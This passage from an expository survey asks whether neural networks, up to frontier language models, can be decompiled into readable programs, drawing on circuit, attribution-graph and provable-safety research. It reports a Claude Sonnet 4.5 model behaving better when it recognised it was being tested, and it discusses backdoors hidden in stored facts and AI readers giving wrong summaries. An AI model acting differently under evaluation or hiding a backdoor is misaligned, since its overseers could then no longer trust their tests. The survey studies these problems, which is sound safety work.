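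The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when they froze the rest of the model at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models with almost no zero weights) that predicted code equally well.

The clearest circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues present this as a diagram, but it could be written in the style of RASP:

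```
is_quote   = tokens in {'("', "('"}
quote_type = 1 if tokens == '("' else -1
found      = aggregate(select(is_quote, True, ==), quote_type)
answer     = '")' if found > 0 else "')"
```

This is still a circuit that a person has summarized in code. To turn it into a decompiled program, someone would have to run the code on new strings and compare its choices with the model's. The code would also need a rule for when to close a string, because the task only offers a choice between the two closing quotes.

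A second circuit decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. The D-RASP program for nested brackets also uses averages, but it measures them against the share of the start marker, so the length of the input cancels out. The language model's circuit lacks this correction, so its average depends on the input's length. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10.

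Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model fail, and it did. Such lists also made dense models of similar ability fail. Predicting failures on untested inputs is one of the main things an auditor would want from a decompiled program.

These examples are favourable because the team read only three circuits closely and chose them for looking simple. Each took about a day. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly interpretable. Reading a circuit without a task in mind would be harder. The main parts of the quote circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, but those of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts that the description leaves out add another 1,217.

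Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits matter. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, which is a stricter test than freezing the other parts of the model at their averages.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, partly because of hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on everything else, including calculations with scattered nonzero weights. The team also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that nobody will be able to build a readable frontier model this way, or fully interpret an existing one.

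The researchers also tried the method on an existing four-layer dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. They then changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the dense model stores the same variables, but it could compute them differently.

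### Python functions for single weights

Since a sparse model has relatively few nonzero weights, researchers can try to explain them one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate Python functions describing them. One kind of function looks like this:

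```
tokens[pos-1] == '"' and tokens[pos].isalpha()
```

One function returns true at a word that follows a double quote. Scoring a function meant removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the function was true. If removing the weight raises the model's average error by 0.010, and restoring it at those places brings the increase down to 0.002, the function has recovered 80% of the effect. A function passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, if restoring the weight only where the function was false recovered at most 25%, and if the function was true at no more than half of all positions.

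The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with a passing function. For the strictest test, the average score on ten further samples of text had to pass reliably:

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
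| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share as 12 to 31%, which matches none of these columns. On the strictest test, sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short explanation.

These functions are executable, but combining them would not reproduce the model, because each one predicts only when a weight matters. A program would also need to specify what each weight does and how those effects combine.

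### Wiring diagrams for single prompts

Anthropic's researchers have worked on a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Superposition makes its neurons hard to read, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace its MLPs. The transcoder has up to 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active at any token. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

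For a given prompt, they then build an attribution graph:

1. They run the model with the features in place of the MLPs and add error terms that make up for any difference from the original.
2. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the original model produced.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. They remove weak connections, and a person groups and labels the features that remain.
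5. They change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route explains only part of the answer.

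Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Without error terms, the best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues left out easy cases, where the model was at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

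The substitute model can run on any prompt but has millions of features, while the graph is small enough to study but shows the circuit for only one prompt. To turn the graph into a program, someone would have to replace its error terms with actual computation and find rules that hold across prompts.

The program would also need rules for attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", an induction head supplies the name. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended to it. In RASP terms, the graph captures the `aggregate` step but not the `select` step. Kamath and colleagues began to address this in a 2025 follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. According to Gao and colleagues, the resulting attention circuits are usually not simple, because the model spreads the computation over many heads.

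Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another, while the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model uses the chain, the graph misrepresents how that model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose circuits are known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

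Other groups now use attribution graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied them to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and tracing a prompt took from a few seconds to a minute or two. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied them to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that also handles images, and relied on human experts to derive the final circuit. Graphs are quick to produce once the transcoders are trained, but people still have to interpret them.

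### How a language model adds 36 and 59

MIPS extracted the carrying method from a small recurrent network trained on binary addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add differently. In its graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, and another determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for that answer showed the same features as before and no carrying, so a model's explanation of its own method can't replace decompiling it.

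The model needs a lookup table for the last digits because of how its features work. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for these two pairs use the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so both sets of totals add up to the same number. If the first two totals are high enough, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature would also switch on for a wrong pair. The model therefore first uses features for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and later features combine those.

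Researchers disagree about whether this counts as an algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". For example, it classified one neuron as responding to results from 4 to 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead found that models represent numbers partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suggests a more uniform method. Ameisen and colleagues see signs of both, but conclude that the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program".

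The difference may partly depend on how much detail the description includes. The two paths could be summarised like this:

```
ones   = ones_table[a % 10][b % 10]
rough  = rough_sum(a, b)
answer = nearest(rough, ending_in=ones)
```

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Heuristics combined in this way can form a correct algorithm, which never has to carry and gives the right answer whenever the rough sum is less than 5 away from the true one.

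But the model does not follow the three lines exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The three lines also leave `rough_sum` undefined, though it contains much of the complexity. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition. A real decompilation would have to define `rough_sum` and match the model on all 10,000 two-number sums, including any mistakes.

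### Why language models are harder to decompile

A reader can often work out a connection in a small transformer from the weights alone, but in a language model millions of features share one residual stream, so almost all of them are connected. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together. These connections are like dead code in a program, but they can't be identified from the weights alone. The researchers filtered them out by checking which features are active together on real text, but this also hides connections that matter because one feature reliably switches another off.

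MLPs are also a bigger problem in language models. Most MLP operations in the D-RASP programs have a single input, whereas an MLP in a language model can combine thousands of numbers. Even with 30 million features, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. When the model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the part of the graph for the scrambled words was almost all error terms. The researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal, although this is the kind of prompt a safety auditor would most want to understand.

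Language models also store facts, but not as separate entries in a table. To complete a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the 18-layer model combines features for the word "sport" with features for Jordan. The Jordan features include some for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. A decompiler that copied the fact into a table would have to separate it from everything else those features do.

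Different tasks also share features. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in academic citations, where the model uses it to predict that the 36th yearly volume of a journal founded in 1960 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). In `(4 + 5) * 3`, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9, but they also pass the 9 on to the multiplication, and other features make the model write 27 instead. The addition features work like a subroutine that many parts of a program call. Lindsey and colleagues can describe this subroutine fairly well, but how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition is still an open question.

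## Would a program decompiled from a frontier model be readable?

Nobody has decompiled a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, so the answer has to come from argument and from evidence about much smaller networks. The sceptical case has three premises:

1. A frontier model stores an enormous amount of information.
2. A faithful program has to contain that information.
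3. No person can read that much.

### How long would it be?

Companies rarely publish how many parameters (weights and other trained numbers) their largest models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the number from how well models answer about 1,300 factual questions, some very obscure. Li tested 201 models and calibrated the scale on 93 open models of known size. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was current in April 2026, matches the scale's prediction for an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and only two of the open models used for calibration have more than one trillion parameters.

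Other researchers have measured how much information models can store per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits of factual knowledge, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits for models trained on random data, which contains no patterns to learn. The largest model in that study had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to models with trillions is an extrapolation.

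For a comparison with human code, assume that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has 40 million lines and compresses to 150 megabytes. That is 30 bits of information per line. These are round assumptions, and the table is only an illustration:

| Estimate | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Lines of code | Equivalent in Linux kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 trillion | 2 | 100 billion | 2,500 |
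| Middle | 4.7 trillion | 2 | 313 billion | 7,800 |
| High | 15.1 trillion | 3.6 | 1.8 trillion | 45,000 |

Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would finish the kernel in under six years and a program of the middle estimated length in about 43,000 years.

The true length could be lower, because these figures are capacities and a model may not fill its capacity. It could be higher if the program had to reproduce every output exactly, since each weight is typically stored in 8 or 16 bits and all of those bits can affect the result. Even so, the first premise looks safe, because the low estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for the program to be as short as one kernel.

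### Facts and rules

The second premise is true of a faithful program, but a reader may not need to study all of it. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. If all you know about a university is that it was founded between 1500 and 2025, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, however well the program is written. But a procedure can often be rewritten more briefly.

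Li supports the distinction by testing whether facts follow the Densing Law, a trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves about every 3.5 months. If they did, scores on Li's questions should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a given size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the monthly gain was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

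*Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters can store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, so much of the decompiled program might be a table of facts. People could look up entries in that table without reading all of it, as they do with an encyclopedia. The program could therefore be readable if the code that uses the table is short.

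The part that isn't a table may be much smaller. According to Li, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. At 2 bits per parameter and 30 bits per line, the smaller model would be about 470 million lines, or 12 Linux kernels, including all its facts. That is still very long, but teams of programmers do manage large codebases. But the comparison is weak evidence about the newest models' reasoning, and Li did not measure how many parameters each of the three jobs uses.

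Readers also can't always safely skip a table. A single row could be a trojan, or backdoor, that makes the program write gibberish if the prompt contains a certain phrase, and it would look like any other stored fact. And a decompiler would first have to separate the facts from the rules, which language models mix together.

### When the rules are long too

The rules may themselves consist of a great many special cases. Some of the best evidence comes from very small networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

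The smallest of these has 10 parameters, reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on whether the difference between its two output scores is positive or negative. ARC showed that the possible inputs fall into six regions, and that in each region the difference is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive constants for that region. In four regions, it is enough to know which constant is larger to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the constants have to be almost equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,000. The small remaining gap accounts for the mistakes.

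ARC measures an explanation by how many bits of information about the weights a reader has to check. The total here is 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the weights. The 40-bit explanation plausibly meets that standard.

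Explaining a deeper network one region at a time fails because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, which makes the explanation far longer than the weights.

ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 parameters, even though one line of Python can do the same task. The network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, tracks the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC used what it had learned to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but could not match most of the trained network's units to those in the handmade one. The largest network ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

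Huang and colleagues extracted short D-RASP programs from larger networks, which seems to conflict with this, but they pruned the programs and accepted mismatches on up to 10% of inputs. ARC, by contrast, wants to derive the network's accuracy from its weights, so it has to account for the network's mistakes too. A short program may be possible only if it leaves out many small special cases. Leaving them out adds little to the average error, but one of them could be what an auditor is looking for.

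### Three meanings of "readable"

The third premise depends on what "readable" means. In the strictest sense, it means a person can understand every line of the program. In a weaker sense, it means a person can look up any part and understand it when they need to. In a third sense, it means a person can predict the effects of editing the program.

These can come apart. Lee and colleagues could follow individual rules in their 2,000-line Transformer Programs without working out the complete algorithm. Different uses also need different kinds of readability:

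| Use of the program | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Audit: explain one output | look up the parts that produced it |
| Audit: rule out hidden behaviour | understand every line, or prove that none can cause the behaviour |
| Proof that the program has some property | read the statement of the property, but not the program |
| Replacing the network and maintaining the program | predict what a change will do |

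Looking things up in a decompiled program may be hard. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. One commenter replied that no person can hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that giving the reader plenty of time for each question does not solve the problem. To be certain of even one answer, the reader has to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere that would change it.

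Boundaries make ordinary programs easier to read. If a variable exists only inside one function, a reader can usually ignore the rest of the program when working out how it changes. In a transformer, all layers share the residual stream, so a direct translation would consist largely of variables that any later line could use. Pruning removes many of these dependencies. For an audit, a decompiler that could prove which parts of a program never affect each other might be more useful than one that produced shorter code.

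### Trusting a program without reading it

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) accept that people may never read the code. They want people to write a specification and AI systems to extract the algorithm from a trained network, write it as code, and find a proof that the code meets the specification. A simple program would then check the proof.

Finding a proof can mean searching an exponentially large number of possibilities, but checking a proof is quick. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. A person can read the whole checker, and if it is correct, it will reject any false proof, even one from a hostile AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect the decompiled code to run about as efficiently as the network, because they think the advantage of networks is in how easily they learn rather than how they run.

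In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems given a specification could write code and prove it correct for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be turned into code.

Those success rates are for writing new code, not for extracting it from a network. MIPS, from Tegmark's research group, did extract a binary adder that people then proved correct, but from a very small recurrent network. The proposal also doesn't strictly require decompilation, because code that provably meets its specification can be useful even if it works nothing like the network.

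Critics have focused on the specification. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that a proof about the real world relies on a model of the world, so someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and suggest starting with simpler requirements, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer. For a general-purpose assistant, people who avoid reading an enormous program might still have to read a very long specification.

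Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated. But when a property does hold, its proof might simply go through every case, and there could be too many cases for any computer to check.

In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro stressed that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Elsewhere, Omohundro agreed that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical, and proposed "gatekeepers" that stand between a network and its actions in the world. This plan is much more modest, since the gatekeeper has to be verifiable but no one has to read the network behind it.

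### Letting AI systems do the reading

AI systems could read a program that is too long for any person to read. Reading 313 billion lines in a year takes about 10,000 lines a second, which many copies of a model could plausibly manage in parallel. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to take over interpretability, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that agents already run some of the Google DeepMind team's investigations.

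If an AI reads the program for a person, the person receives a summary that could be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises this objection to tools that translate a network's activations into text, since the translating model can make up the thoughts it reports. Executable code makes some mistakes easier to catch. If the AI claims that a function affects only arithmetic, someone can change the function and check whether anything else changes. But a claim that a billion lines contain no backdoor is almost impossible to test this way, so the person would have to trust the AI or demand a proof.

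Tegmark and Omohundro consider having an AI write out its own knowledge as code, but worry that this may require human-level intelligence. If so, the method would become available only after the systems it was meant to make safe. Their alternative is a second AI with full access to the first one's weights. The second AI would have to be capable enough to do the work and trustworthy enough to report the results honestly.

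### Is complete reverse engineering a sensible goal?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the DeepMind team stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering in 2025. The reasons include superposition, approximation errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one. Nanda argued for the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In an interview with Wiblin, he said the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because he saw no way to achieve it before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI.

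The team's main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need anything close to a readable program. However, they knew where to look because the score was suspicious, and a well-hidden behaviour might not produce such a clue.

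*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer, whereas a real debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions. The essay also argues that deeper understanding is more likely to remain useful when AI systems change. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of, and the essay concedes that full understanding might be impossible. It suggests aiming first for an interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018.

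The two sides disagree more about where to put effort than about the facts. The DeepMind team calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and does not want everyone to abandon it. Neither side claims that anyone is close to decompiling a frontier model into a readable program.

### Would the program be as dangerous as the network?

A perfectly faithful program would give the same outputs as the network. If the network would help someone write malware, so would the program, and if both controlled the same tools, they would take the same actions. Reading the program would not change its behavior unless someone acted on what they read.

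A proof can't make a faithful copy safe either. If a network can violate a safety requirement, so can a program that matches it on every input, and no valid proof can show that the program meets the requirement. To be safe, the program has to differ from the network wherever the network is unsafe. Someone has to make those changes without causing new problems, which requires the third kind of readability.

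If an approximate program matches the network on 90% of inputs, safety tests of the network provide little evidence about what the program does on the other 10%. Anyone who deployed the program would have to test it as a new system.

People with bad intentions could also use readable code to find and delete the lines that make a model refuse dangerous requests, or to search its table for dangerous knowledge. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* argues that interpretability will advance AI capabilities faster than safety, and that people could still hand over control to AI systems even if interpretability fully succeeds.

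The safer option is to extract only the part that people need. Tegmark's example is a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discovered one, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer. A program extracted this way can do only what its own code allows, whatever else the original network could do. For example, the adder that MIPS produced can only add binary numbers.
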